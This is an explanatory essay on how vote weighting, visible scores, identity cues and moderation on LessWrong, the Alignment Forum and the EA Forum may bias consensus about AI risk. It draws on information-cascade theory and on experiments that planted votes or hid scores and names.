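# How voting, reputation and profile displays shape consensus about AI risk

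## How votes and visible reputation can turn judgements into consensus

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes severe harm, up to human extinction. Much of the argument about it takes place on a few discussion sites where readers vote on what others write. The votes add up to a public score, which helps determine what the next reader sees first. Since the early 1990s, economists have had a theory of how sensible people who watch one another's choices can come to agree on something false, and it partly applies to these sites.

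A reader opens a discussion on LessWrong and comes to a comment arguing that AI systems will probably stay under human control. Before reading the argument, she sees the writer's name, which she may recognise, and two numbers. One is karma, the net score from votes on whether people want to see more of this kind of thing. The other comes from a separate vote on whether the comment is right. If karma is 45 and agreement is −20, she knows that earlier readers found the comment worth having but mistaken. This section examines how those numbers affect her own judgement, and the group's judgement once hundreds of readers have seen them.

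### The forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of his essays on how to reason well. The site's moderators write in their guide for new users that he also wanted to help people think about AI, and that the team running the site mostly wants powerful AI to turn out well for humanity. The Alignment Forum, opened in 2018, has a narrower focus on alignment research, which studies how to get AI systems to act in line with human values. The two sites share software and a database, and Lightcone Infrastructure runs both. According to the Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, only about 50 to 100 members could post there without review in 2021. Everyone else could submit work for review, or publish on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promoted it to the Forum.

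The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that funds and staffs much work on AI risk. According to the forum's *Effective Altruism Forum* page, it launched in 2014, was rebuilt in 2018, and is supported by the Centre for Effective Altruism. It has adopted LessWrong's system of two votes on comments. Under the rules in the EA Forum manual, only the appreciation vote changes the writer's karma.

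AI risk is a hard case for any such system because its largest claims cannot be checked soon. A programmer who doubts an answer about code can run the code. Some claims about AI, such as what the next models will be able to do, are settled within months. But nobody can check this year whether machines much more capable than people would escape control, and a decade without catastrophe would not settle the question. The Alignment Forum's founders called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on basic methods. People in that position rely on each other's judgement. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, cite a 1955 experiment in which the less certain people were of their own judgement, the more other people's judgements swayed them.

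### Three routes

A site's software can change what people see by sorting comments by score, collapsing those with low scores and putting those with high scores on the front page. LessWrong's moderators describe karma as integral to how the site "promotes (or hides) content". When a few early voters downvote an argument, most of its potential readers never see it and so can't disagree with those voters.

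Design can also affect readers' opinions of what they see. They may judge a comment more favourably because others visibly liked it, which is called herding, or because of an identity cue (a name, score or affiliation shown beside the text). Experimenters have measured herding on a news site by adding votes at random.

Votes can also affect who keeps writing, since someone whose posts do badly may lose heart and leave. Moderators can influence this more directly. On LessWrong, they review every newcomer's first post or comment, hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard, and can limit how often a user posts or comments. On the Alignment Forum, they control participation through membership. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* is a public complaint by a researcher whom the moderators turned down after a process the researcher found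 long and opaque. The complaint is one person's account of one decision, and it doesn't show that the applicant's opinions played any part.

Visibility, judgement and participation should be considered separately because they leave different evidence and need different remedies. Hiding scores for the first day might reduce herding, but it would not bring back a writer who left last year, and a record of votes on existing comments cannot show what that person would have written. The three also reinforce one another. A few early downvotes push a comment down the page, fewer people read it, and the low score remains because nobody corrects it.

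### How a cascade forms

People can herd without being vain or cowardly. Two 1992 papers showed this independently, and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the plainer illustration. A hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking restaurant A is 51% likely to be the better one. Each person also has a private tip of equal quality, and 99 of the tips favour B. The one person with a tip for A happens to go first, and chooses A. The second person infers the first one's tip, which cancels out her own, so she follows the slight initial lean towards A. She would have chosen A whichever tip she had, so the third person learns nothing about her tip from her choice. He is therefore in the same position she was, and so is everyone after him. All hundred eat at A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

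Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch named this an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence, so the later choices add no information. Their model fits a forum vote fairly well. Suppose a claim is correct, readers start with no lean either way, and each reader's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time. Readers vote up or down in turn, seeing all the votes so far, and toss a coin if those votes and their own evidence balance out.

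Ann votes first and follows her own evidence, so she votes up with probability 0.7. Bob can read her evidence off her vote. If his agrees, he votes the same way; if it conflicts, the two cancel and he tosses the coin. After an upvote from Ann, then, Bob votes up with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. After a downvote from her he votes down with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Carol, third in line, faces one of these situations:

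| First two votes | Probability, if the claim is correct | What Carol does |
|---|---|---|
| Both up | 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5% | Votes up, whatever her own evidence |
| Both down | 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5% | Votes down, whatever her own evidence |
| One of each | 21% | Follows her own evidence, as Ann did |

In the top row, an upvote is Carol's best guess even if her own evidence suggests the claim is wrong. Two upvotes are about three times as likely if the claim is correct as if it is wrong (59.5 against 19.5). Her contrary evidence reduces those odds by a factor of 7/3, which still leaves the claim about 57% likely to be correct. Everyone after her can work out that she would have upvoted whatever her own evidence was, so they learn nothing from her vote and do the same.

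When the first two votes split, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again with the next pair. The chance of ending in a correct cascade is therefore 0.595 ÷ 0.79, or 75.3%, and the group settles on the wrong answer 24.7% of the time. In general, if private evidence has accuracy p, the chance of a correct cascade is p(1 + p) ÷ (2 − 2p + 2p²). After ten voters, the chance that no cascade has begun is about 1 in 2,400.

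A group that votes in secret and counts at the end can be much more reliable. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the proof. With 101 voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 77,000 votes. The public group has the same evidence but wastes nearly all of it, and its later members do only slightly better than the 70% each would have managed alone.

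Two further results apply to forums. A net score is enough to start a cascade, because voters need to see only the difference between upvotes and downvotes, not the order in which they were cast. Once a cascade has started, later votes add no evidence, so a score of +200 holds no more evidence than a score of +2 did. Banerjee's remedy was to keep the first few people from seeing anyone else's choice, a rule everyone might accept if they did not yet know their place in the queue. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), describes an old precedent. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in order from most junior to most senior.

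### Where real forums differ

The model leaves out discussion. Its voters see how others voted but not why, whereas a forum consists largely of people giving reasons. If everyone could see everyone else's evidence, the group would eventually converge on the truth, but partial sharing helps much less. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in the review that wrong cascades can last forever even if each person sees the private evidence of the person before them. They also show that wrong cascades still occur if asking others for their reasons takes any time or effort, as reading a thread of two hundred comments does.

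Voters in the model also gain by being right, so they vote for whatever seems most likely once they have seen the score. Forum voters get no reward for being right, and they can abstain or ignore the score and vote on their own impression. Those who vote on their own impression add new evidence to the total. Even a modest number of them can reverse a wrong cascade, provided that other voters know roughly how many there are. The 25% figure is therefore best read as an illustration of what public voting can do to good evidence, not as an estimate of how often LessWrong is wrong.

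Forums violate the assumption of independence most thoroughly, which also weakens the reassuring half of the comparison. Secret ballots keep votes from influencing each other, but the voters still share sources, concepts and habits of argument. LessWrong's moderators, for example, strongly encourage newcomers to read Yudkowsky's essays before they post. When many voters rely on the same misleading source, a majority vote among 101 people may be little more reliable than one among five. Changing how scores are displayed would not fix this.

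How firmly a mistaken consensus holds depends on what produced it. In the 1992 model, cascades are brittle because everyone knows they rest on the evidence of one or two people. Even a public fact weaker than a single voter's private evidence can break a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues modelled a thousand people whose private evidence is right 75% of the time. They end in the right cascade 81% of the time with no outside news, 86% if one public item of the same quality arrives on average, and 98% if ten do. On the largest questions about AI, such items are scarce. Consensus hardens if people forget that earlier voters were copying and count each vote as separate evidence. In models of this error covered by the review, people can grow ever more certain of a false answer. Penalties for deviating also harden consensus, because people who conform to avoid sanctions don't change course over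 small news. Lost karma and rate limits are mild sanctions, so a forum may contain both brittle and firm agreement, and the two look alike until contrary evidence arrives.

### The case for scores, and a test for suppression

Despite these problems, forums need some way to choose what people read first, and scores provide one. The Alignment Forum received about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments in just under three years, more than most of its readers could get through. Its founders regarded votes as a form of peer review. *Meta*, a LessWrong post on karma and social influence, describes a similar case for scoring. Its writer had once strictly opposed all scoring of comments, but largely changed their mind after watching how LessWrong's users voted, even though they knew of the experimental evidence of herding.

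Reputation can also be evidence. If Ann has a visible mark of being a better judge than the rest, Bob defers to her even when his own evidence conflicts with her judgement, and so does everyone after him, so the whole group is exactly as accurate as Ann. The group was right 75% of the time without the mark, so the mark helps if Ann is right 90% of the time. It makes the group worse if she is right 71% of the time, because Bob no longer contributes anything. Whether a displayed reputation helps therefore depends on how much more reliable the person is than the others, and on whether the number measures reliability on the question at hand. Karma earned for clear posts about statistics may be weak evidence that someone can forecast human extinction.

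A low score on a dissenting post doesn't by itself show that a forum suppresses dissent, because some dissenting posts are bad and bad arguments should score badly. In what follows, a low score shows suppression only if an equally good post on the other side would have scored higher. The same test applies when a post is hidden or its writer is rate-limited. Dissent here means disagreeing with what most of a site's voters believe, so on a forum where most voters dismiss AI risk, someone who takes it seriously is a dissenter.

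Suppose posts doubting AI risk average 12 points on some site and posts stressing it average 40. The gap might reflect bias, or it might arise because most of the doubting posts come from newcomers who haven't read the earlier debate. To separate these explanations, a researcher could ask judges from both camps to rate the posts with names and scores removed. Both camps are needed because judges who share the majority's premises will tend to find the dissenting argument weaker. A better test would randomly vary one feature, such as the displayed score, and leave the text unchanged.

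A few high-scoring critical posts don't show that a forum's voting is unbiased, though its defenders often cite them. If critics must meet a higher standard to be upvoted, the posts that meet it will be unusually good and will score well even if the voting is biased. Comparing scores also misses the people who saw how earlier critics had fared and decided not to post.

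## Planted votes and hidden names on a news site

To measure herding, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) added fake votes to randomly chosen comments on a news site where users vote each other's comments up or down. The experiment, reported in *Social Influence Bias*, ran for five months. The researchers cannot name the site for legal reasons, but MIT News likens it to Reddit.

### One planted vote

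The experiment covered 101,281 comments. The researchers gave 4,049 of them an upvote, gave 1,942 a downvote and left the rest alone. After a planted upvote, the next viewer was 32% more likely to upvote than the first viewer of an untouched comment. The advantage accumulated, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high score. A planted downvote made both further downvotes and upvotes more likely, and the final scores were no different from those of untouched comments.

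Sinan Aral, one of the researchers, told MIT News that people are more sceptical of negative influence and tend to correct it. A simpler mechanism could produce much of the same result. According to the paper's abstract, both kinds of planted vote changed opinions and brought out more voters, on a site where people tended to upvote anyway. Suppose that 1,000 people see a comment, 50 of them vote, and 80% of those votes are up. Suppose also that any planted vote draws ten more voters, who split the same way, and persuades three voters to switch to its side. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the planted vote itself:

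| Planted vote | Upvotes | Downvotes | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Up | 51 | 9 | 42 |
| Down | 45 | 15 | 30 |

Persuasion is equally strong in both directions here, but only the upvote has a lasting effect. After the downvote, the extra voters happen to cancel out the three who switched. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, told MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's users tended towards approval, and that other sites might differ.

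The site lets users mark others as people they like or dislike. According to a news story reposted by Observatório da Imprensa, a Brazilian media-watch site, a commenter's friends were likely to offset a planted downvote, but enemies did not try to offset a planted upvote. A commenter with few friends might therefore recover less well from a planted downvote, although the average result does not show whether that happened.

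The researchers also had to work out how much of the effect was a change of opinion. In the example above, ten extra voters who split 80 to 20 would raise the net score from 30 to 36 without anyone judging the comment differently. Three voters switching from down to up would also raise it to 36. The share of upvotes distinguishes the two cases, since it stays at 80% in the first and rises to 86% in the second. But the share could also rise because a planted upvote attracts people who upvote nearly everything. According to Taylor's blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, the researchers had observed the same users many times, so they could compare the share of upvotes within groups of similar users. They found little sign that planted votes attracted a different kind of voter, but the share of upvotes did change within groups. Taylor concludes that changed opinion is at least one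 significant part of the effect. "Opinion" here means how people voted, since nobody asked the voters whether they had come to believe what the comment claimed.

Planted upvotes attracted further upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT, general news or "fun". The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether a topic's subjectivity or emotional content might explain the difference, but the experiment cannot settle this. The 4,049 planted upvotes averaged fewer than 600 per topic, so some of the differences may be noise.

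### When the software also sorts by score

The site listed comments by time, so a planted vote changed the number beside a comment but not its place on the page. That suits a test of judgement, but on most forums a score also affects how visible a comment is. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar test on Reddit, which sorts posts and comments by their votes. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked a new post every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, with equal odds. A second program did the same for comments on posts that were gaining popularity. Four days later the programs recorded the scores, and the researchers subtracted the planted votes.

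| Experiment | Average effect of a planted upvote | Average effect of a planted downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments sorted by time (Muchnik and colleagues) | +25% | No lasting difference |
| Reddit posts (Glenski and Weninger) | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit comments (Glenski and Weninger) | No clear effect | −37% |

On Reddit, downvotes had lasting effects. Glenski and Weninger attribute the results for posts largely to visibility, since an upvoted post moves up the page and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. A post with a planted upvote was also about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points. For comments, they suspect that a single downvote sometimes pushed a comment out of the 200 that Reddit displays by default, but they did not record the comments' positions.

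The result for posts is more reliable than the one for comments. With equal odds, each group should have had about 32,160 comments, give or take a few hundred, but 35,704 were upvoted, 31,830 were downvoted and 28,952 were left alone. Those gaps are too large to be chance, so something other than the random draw affected which comments ended up in the data, and the 37% may partly reflect that. Most comments also never received a vote, and a few very popular ones dominate the averages. When the researchers compared whole distributions, they found a small upward shift after planted upvotes on comments, so "no clear effect" applies only to the average.

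Results also varied across Reddit's boards. Among the 500 that supplied the most posts, planted upvotes had a statistically significant effect in 22% and planted downvotes in 21.6%. Many boards probably had too few posts to reveal a real effect. Even so, a site-wide average is a poor guide to any one community.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Planting a vote measures the effect of one nudge, but not how differently a whole discussion might have gone if other people had arrived first, because each discussion happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, solved this by creating several histories at once. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom they recruited through a website for teenagers. Each person could listen to, rate and download the songs.

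Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", which all began with zero downloads and displayed only their own counts. They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the people who saw no counts.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular than among people choosing independently. The hits also differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random positions on a grid. In the second, people who saw download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. The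 layout changed along with the order, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sorting, but the result fits what happened to posts on Reddit.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, later reanalysed the data and split each choice into two steps, deciding to listen and deciding to download. The counts influenced which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. On the news site, popularity also changed how people voted on a comment once they saw it. One plausible reason for the difference is that people can tell whether they like a song by listening to it, but may finish reading an argument about AI without knowing whether it is right, which leaves more room for other people's verdicts to influence them.

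Salganik and Watts also tested whether a good song could recover from a bad start. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants, they inverted the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The best songs eventually recovered, but popularity matched appeal less closely than before and people downloaded fewer songs overall. If forum posts behave the same way, scores are most reliable at the extremes. Between two middling posts, the difference in score may depend a good deal on who happened to read them first.

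### Hiding the score

If visible scores bias voters, a site could hide those scores. In 2011, Hacker News, a forum for programmers and start-up founders, stopped showing readers the scores of other people's comments. Since 2013, Reddit has let the moderators of each board hide the scores of new comments for up to a day. In July 2014, it replaced the separate totals of upvotes and downvotes on posts with an approximate score.

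The effects of these changes are hard to isolate because they were not experiments. Hacker News changed its display for everyone at once, so new users or new subjects could have caused any later difference in voting. Reddit's moderators chose whether to hide scores, and the boards that hid them may already have differed from the others. Wu and Huberman's comparison of two rating sites, described by Glenski and Weninger, has the same problem. Ratings followed regular patterns on the site that hid earlier ratings until a person had voted, while opinion on the site that showed them either stayed neutral or formed a polarised consensus. This difference is consistent with herding, but the sites also had different users and different things to rate.

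Hiding the number is also only a partial remedy if the software still sorts by it, because readers can infer that the top comment has done well and may never reach the bottom one. In an experiment by Lerman and Hogg, cited by Glenski and Weninger, random order produced the least biased ratings but could leave readers with many uninteresting posts.

### Hiding the name

Readers also see who wrote a comment. *Identity effects in social media* (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023) reports an 89-week experiment on the effect of showing commenters' names, run on a site of the same type. More than 6,400 people viewed about 350,000 comments by 3,725 commenters. Each time someone viewed a comment, the software decided at random whether to show the commenter's username. According to an early abstract that Taylor (2014) posted in *New Working Paper*, 5% of viewers saw no name. Because different people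 saw the same comment with and without its author's name, differences in quality between comments cannot explain the results.

People whose earlier comments had scored well got more upvotes when viewers could see their names, while people with poor records got fewer. Viewers were also more likely to upvote someone who had upvoted them before. The researchers report that identity cues account for 28% to 61% of the variation in voting associated with commenters' production (how much they had posted), reputation (how well their comments had scored) and reciprocity (earlier votes between commenter and viewer).

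The 28% in that range is the name's share of the link between a commenter's reputation and upvotes, and the 61% is the corresponding share for downvotes. When viewers could not see the name, a given rise in reputation still went with more upvotes, by 0.424 in the units of the researchers' model, presumably because reputation partly tracks how well people write. Showing the name added a further 0.163, so its share for upvotes is 0.163 ÷ (0.163 + 0.424), or 28%.

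Neither number is a share of the total variation in votes. The full models, names included, explain only about 4% to 12% of that variation. A press release from MIT Sloan (2022) incorrectly says that the presence or absence of identity cues explained over half of the variance in users' decisions to vote up or down.

The formulas and the model estimates appear in a reanalysis for the Institute for Replication, which promotes checks of published social science. Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, ran the original code on the original data, which came to about 12.6 million viewings. They recovered nearly the same ratios for votes. Those for replies moved more:

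| Commenter's record | Upvotes: original, rerun | Downvotes: original, rerun | Replies: original, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 38%, 37% | 52%, 53% | 35%, 43% |
| Reputation | 28%, 26% | 61%, 60% | 25%, 15% |
| Reciprocity | 45%, 45% | 56%, 56% | 38%, 32% |

Chand and colleagues report a new range of 15% to 60%. The lower end is below the original 25% because the new range includes replies, which the original left out. For votes alone, the new range is 26% to 60%. The 15% and the original 25% each depend on an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

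The figures for production have a different weakness. When names were hidden, commenters got fewer upvotes as their output grew (−0.207), and showing the name offset part of that decline (+0.127). The formula ignores the minus sign, so the resulting 38% is not a meaningful share. The estimate behind the 52% for downvotes is also not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The results for reputation and reciprocity are more robust, and a different statistical model gave similar ratios. But the rerun used data from the same site, so it doesn't show how much names matter elsewhere.

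People voted faster when they could see the commenter's name. Taylor and colleagues consider this consistent with a mental shortcut, in which viewers recognise the commenter and vote based on their existing opinion of that person. This would explain how upvotes can lead to more upvotes by improving a commenter's reputation. Fast votes aren't necessarily bad, though, because a reputation can be good evidence.

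The researchers propose hiding commenters' names from only some viewers and counting those viewers' votes as a separate signal when ranking comments. In simulations, this improved the quality of what readers saw. A live test would probably yield few such votes. The experiment recorded only about 36 viewings per comment, so if 5% of viewers saw no name, that would be about two people per comment, and most viewers don't vote. A site would have to hide names far more often, or use the signal only for comments with large audiences.

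### What downvoted writers do next

Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, found that writers whose comments were downvoted went on to comment more. Their data covered 42 million comments and 140 million votes from the comment sections of CNN, the right-wing political site Breitbart, the games site IGN and the Korean pop site Allkpop.

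The researchers could not assign votes at random, so they looked for naturally occurring pairs of similar comments. They trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its wording alone. They then paired comments that had the same predicted share and came from commenters with similar records, but where one had been received well and the other badly. This produced 35,640 pairs on CNN. The researchers then tracked each commenter's next three comments.

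Authors whose comments were badly received went on to write comments that the model rated lower, and they posted about 30% more often. Authors whose comments were well received posted about 20% more often but did not write noticeably better. Those who got no feedback posted about 15% less often and were the most likely to leave. Downvoted authors also gave out more downvotes in the following week. Voters seemed to hold the earlier comment against its author. On CNN, a downvoted author's later comments in the same discussion received a share of upvotes 48 percentage points lower than predicted from their wording.

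The matching depends on the model's rough estimates of comment quality, which explained about a quarter of the variation in human ratings of the same comments. Two comments with the same estimated quality could differ in ways that readers noticed at once, such as sarcasm or a false claim. If a commenter was already losing his temper, that alone might explain why he collected downvotes, posted more and wrote worse. The researchers doubt that quarrels explain everything, because the changes continued in other discussions and mostly different people did the voting. They also say that the apparent grudge might be smaller with a better model. Their results are good evidence that downvotes failed to improve or silence news commenters, but weaker evidence that downvotes made them worse.

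### A small expert forum

None of these experiments used experts arguing about a specialised subject. Later sections cover randomized tests of peer reviewers and an anchoring experiment on LessWrong, which come closer. We can still work out some differences from how the effects arise.

The most important caveat is that the reassuring result about downvotes may not hold for dissenting comments. On the news site, a planted downvote drew extra attention, which repaired the score because most of the new voters were inclined to upvote. A comment that contradicts what most of a forum believes may meet voters with the opposite inclination. Suppose that only 40% of its 50 votes are up, for a net score of −10. If a planted downvote again draws ten more voters who split the same way, and persuades three to switch from up to down, the score falls to −18, so the extra attention adds to the damage. This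 is an inference from the mechanism, and nobody has measured it on an AI-risk forum.

Chance should matter more where fewer people vote, since each early vote makes up more of the total. But readers of a specialist forum may know enough to judge an argument for themselves, as the music listeners did once they had heard a song. The results by topic don't show which effect is stronger, because a post about AI risk might belong with IT, where upvotes did not attract more upvotes, or with politics, where they did.

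Names probably carry more weight in a small community, because regular readers know most of the regular writers. Acerbi (2016), in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, reviews the theory that people copy those whom others respect because skill is hard to judge from outside. This works well in small societies, where skills overlap and respected people tend to be competent in general. It becomes less reliable as people specialise, and even a small forum on AI risk covers machine learning, economics, philosophy and forecasting. Hiding names would also work less well there than on a large news site, since regular readers can often recognise a colleague by style or favourite argument.

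The findings about downvoted writers may transfer least to discussions of AI risk. A news commenter loses little by being unpopular and can reply as often as he likes. A researcher who posts under her own name has more reason to stop, because her readers may include colleagues, employers and funders. On LessWrong, moderators can also limit how often she posts, which gives her less opportunity to reply.

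## How LessWrong counts and displays votes

A single vote on LessWrong can change a score by 1 to 16 points, depending on the voter's karma and on whether the voter clicks the button or holds it down. On the news site where Muchnik and colleagues planted votes, every vote counted for one point. LessWrong readers also cast a second vote on whether a comment is right, and many posts about AI have another score that only members of the Alignment Forum can change. These rules affect whose early votes can lead others to vote the same way, and how easily later voters can stop that.

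### Vote weights

One click casts a normal vote, and holding the button casts a strong one. A normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. The developer jimrandomh and others list the full scale on a page of the site, which includes these steps:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
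| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Each extra point in a user's strong vote requires roughly twice as much karma as the one before. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, an announcement by the site's team, most long-term users have a strong vote of around 8 or 9 points, and a few reach 14.

Suppose ten newcomers upvote a comment arguing that AI will probably stay under human control, and two users with 10,000 karma strongly downvote it. The newcomers add 10 points and the other two subtract 18, so its score is −8, leaving aside the author's own vote. If all votes counted equally, it would be +8. Readers who hover over the score can see how many people voted, but not that most of them upvoted the comment.

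The LessWrong team weights votes mainly so that people who have earned the community's trust have more influence than new sign-ups, according to the *LessWrong FAQ* (2019). One developer has argued that elsewhere on the internet, newcomers dominate the voting whenever a thread becomes popular. The top posts on many Reddit boards, for example, often have little to do with the board's subject. The same developer thinks weighted voting may have helped LessWrong more than anything else he worked on, though he calls it messy. Another developer said that giving every reader's upvote the same weight would reward posts that are clickable, tribal or merely inoffensive.

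Critics object mainly that the system rewards exaggeration. When a controversial comment has a low score, readers can't tell whether many people disliked it or a few people used strong votes. Anyone who suspects strong votes has a reason to use them too. The moderators forbid mass downvoting and voting from second accounts, but when they introduced strong votes in 2018, they relied on good faith and the small nuisance of holding down a button to prevent overuse. Several users with heavy votes say they hold back. One, whose strong vote is worth 10 points, rarely uses it on comments because most comments score between 0 and 10. Any such restraint gives less scrupulous users more influence.

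Whether nine to one is a sensible ratio depends on how much better the experienced voter's judgement is. If newcomers judge independently and are each right 60% of the time, one newcomer's vote that a claim is true multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and nine such votes multiply them by about 38. An experienced voter would have to be right 97.5% of the time for one vote to provide as much evidence. If newcomers are right only 55% of the time, the required accuracy falls to 86%. It falls further if the newcomers all rely on the same source, because their nine votes then provide less evidence than nine independent ones. Nobody knows how accurate either group is on the largest questions about AI.

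Karma is also an imperfect measure of judgement, because a user's total is the sum of the scores on everything they have written. In *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), a developer worried that people could "grind" karma just by being active, since readers upvote far more readily than they downvote. The developer suggested counting downvotes two or three times in a writer's total. One user replied that the community already seemed cold and that harsher penalties would drive more people away. Another proposal was to let karma decay, so that influence would depend on how fast people earned karma rather than how long they had been on the site.

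Weighted voting can also create a feedback loop in which readers upvote a writer whose views they share, the writer's votes gain weight, and those votes help decide which views do well next. The scale limits this effect, since going from 1,000 to 10,000 karma raises a strong vote only from 6 points to 9. Karma also gives users moderation powers. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, users with more than 50 karma can delete comments on their own personal blog posts and ban people from commenting there. Those with more than 2,000 can do the same on posts that moderators have chosen for the front page.

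### What the score controls

Every new post and comment starts with a vote from its author. This used to be a strong vote, and one user complained that a typical comment's score therefore reflected who had posted it more than what anyone else thought. In July 2018, the developers changed it to a normal vote for comments but kept the strong vote for posts. Under that rule, a newcomer's post starts at 1 point and a post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9.

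The front page ranks posts by score and age, using the same formula as Hacker News, so posts with more points stay near the top for longer. Moderators also choose about three posts a week to feature and email to more than 30,000 subscribers.

LessWrong hides posts and comments with low scores. CannibalSmith's *Positivist's guide to voting*, written for the old version of the site, advises readers to upvote whatever they want to see at the top of the page. A reply adds that voting a comment below −4 hides it until a reader clicks on it. On the current site, posts that reach −5 are hidden even from the page that lists all posts, unless a reader changes the settings. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, mentioned this threshold in a discussion of *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* (2026), a critique by the alignment researcher Alex Turner.

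If the 2018 rule on authors' votes still applies, one person can hide a newcomer's post, because a strong downvote from a user with 1,000 karma takes it from 1 point to −5. A post by an author with 10,000 karma starts at 9, so hiding it would take three such votes. Upvotes could restore either post, but few people will come across it once it is hidden. In response to Turner's critique, someone suggested that the site collapse a comment only after at least two people have downvoted it.

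Some users deliberately counteract other people's votes. In the discussion of the 2018 update, one user described voting towards the score a comment ought to have. If two comments each deserved 10 points and one stood at 18, this user might strongly downvote that one and leave the other alone. Such voting can cancel the effect of an early vote. Suppose everyone who reads a comment thinks it deserves 10 points, and one early strong vote gives it 9. Readers who vote towards 10 will stop upvoting once the comment gets there, so the early vote doesn't change the final score. If they instead ignored the score and voted on their own opinion of the comment, those 9 points would stay in the total.

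Another user objected that voting towards a target score makes the group's opinion harder to estimate, because these voters cancel out other people's votes beyond the target. The final score can also depend on the order in which people vote. A defender answered that such voting measures quality, whereas an ordinary total partly measures how many people read the comment. The objector then conceded that voting towards a target might convey more information, since it counteracts the advantage visible comments have in gathering votes. Nobody has measured how many LessWrong users vote this way, so the net effect of herding and target voting on the site is unknown.

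### A second score for specialists

Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where it has two scores. The main score combines karma from both sites, while the second counts only votes by Forum members. Visitors to the Forum see only the second score, so the same post can look well received on one site and poorly received on the other.

This arrangement keeps general readers from outvoting specialists, but it makes the choice of specialists important. According to *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the Forum's guide, doing very good professional work on alignment is not enough for membership. The administrators are likely to offer membership only when several members are excited about someone's research. The guide doesn't mention opinions as a criterion, but researchers who think that most members are on the wrong track may find it harder to excite them.

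An administrator gave a more informal account in *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*. People could get invited by writing good LessWrong comments that members then promoted to the Forum, by being known to him for alignment work he thought was good, or by attending certain events. He had recently gone through a batch of old applications and approved three or four people, as far as he could remember.

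*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* is a complaint by a researcher who was not a member of the Forum and so could not answer comments there on a long post they had co-written, which summarised 70 papers on interpretability. In August 2021, the administrators introduced rules that let non-members join discussions of their own posts on the Forum. People who submit work for review get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if the answer is no. In the meantime, the submission appears on LessWrong, and the administrators may consider its reception there, which gives LessWrong's readers some influence over what appears on the Forum.

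### Agreement votes

A single vote combines a reader's judgements of whether a comment is correct and whether it is useful. A reader who learned something from a comment they think is wrong must either upvote a mistake or downvote a useful contribution. The LessWrong team ran *Open Thread Jan 2022 Vote Experiment* (2022), in which readers could rate comments on several scales, with labels such as "truth", "aim", "clarity" and "seeking". Some users wanted to be able to turn the extra scales off, or to see them only on comments whose authors asked for them.

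The team settled on two kinds of vote and made them standard on all new comment threads in June 2022. The overall vote affects a comment's position on the page and its author's karma, while the agreement vote affects neither. The designers wanted good comments to be able to rise even if many readers thought they were mistaken. Posts still have only the overall vote.

The new system sometimes works as they hoped. In *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, the organiser of the site's annual vote thanks Zack Davis for being the reviewer readers disagreed with most, and says at least one of his reviews influenced the organiser's own votes. Under the old system, the same disagreement might have lowered his reviews' scores.

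When the team launched the feature, many users liked it, but others raised several objections:

- People would go on upvoting what they agreed with, since only the overall vote affects visibility and karma. One user defended doing so, because a correct comment is usually more worth recommending than an incorrect one.
- A click would replace a reply. Before the change, someone who disagreed had a reason to work out why and write it down. An agreement button could satisfy the same urge with no thought at all.
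- Disagreement might hurt more than a downvote. One frequent contributor expected to spend much less time on the site, because a large negative number would mark him as an outsider on everything he wrote.
- A comment often makes several claims, and a single number can't show which one people reject.

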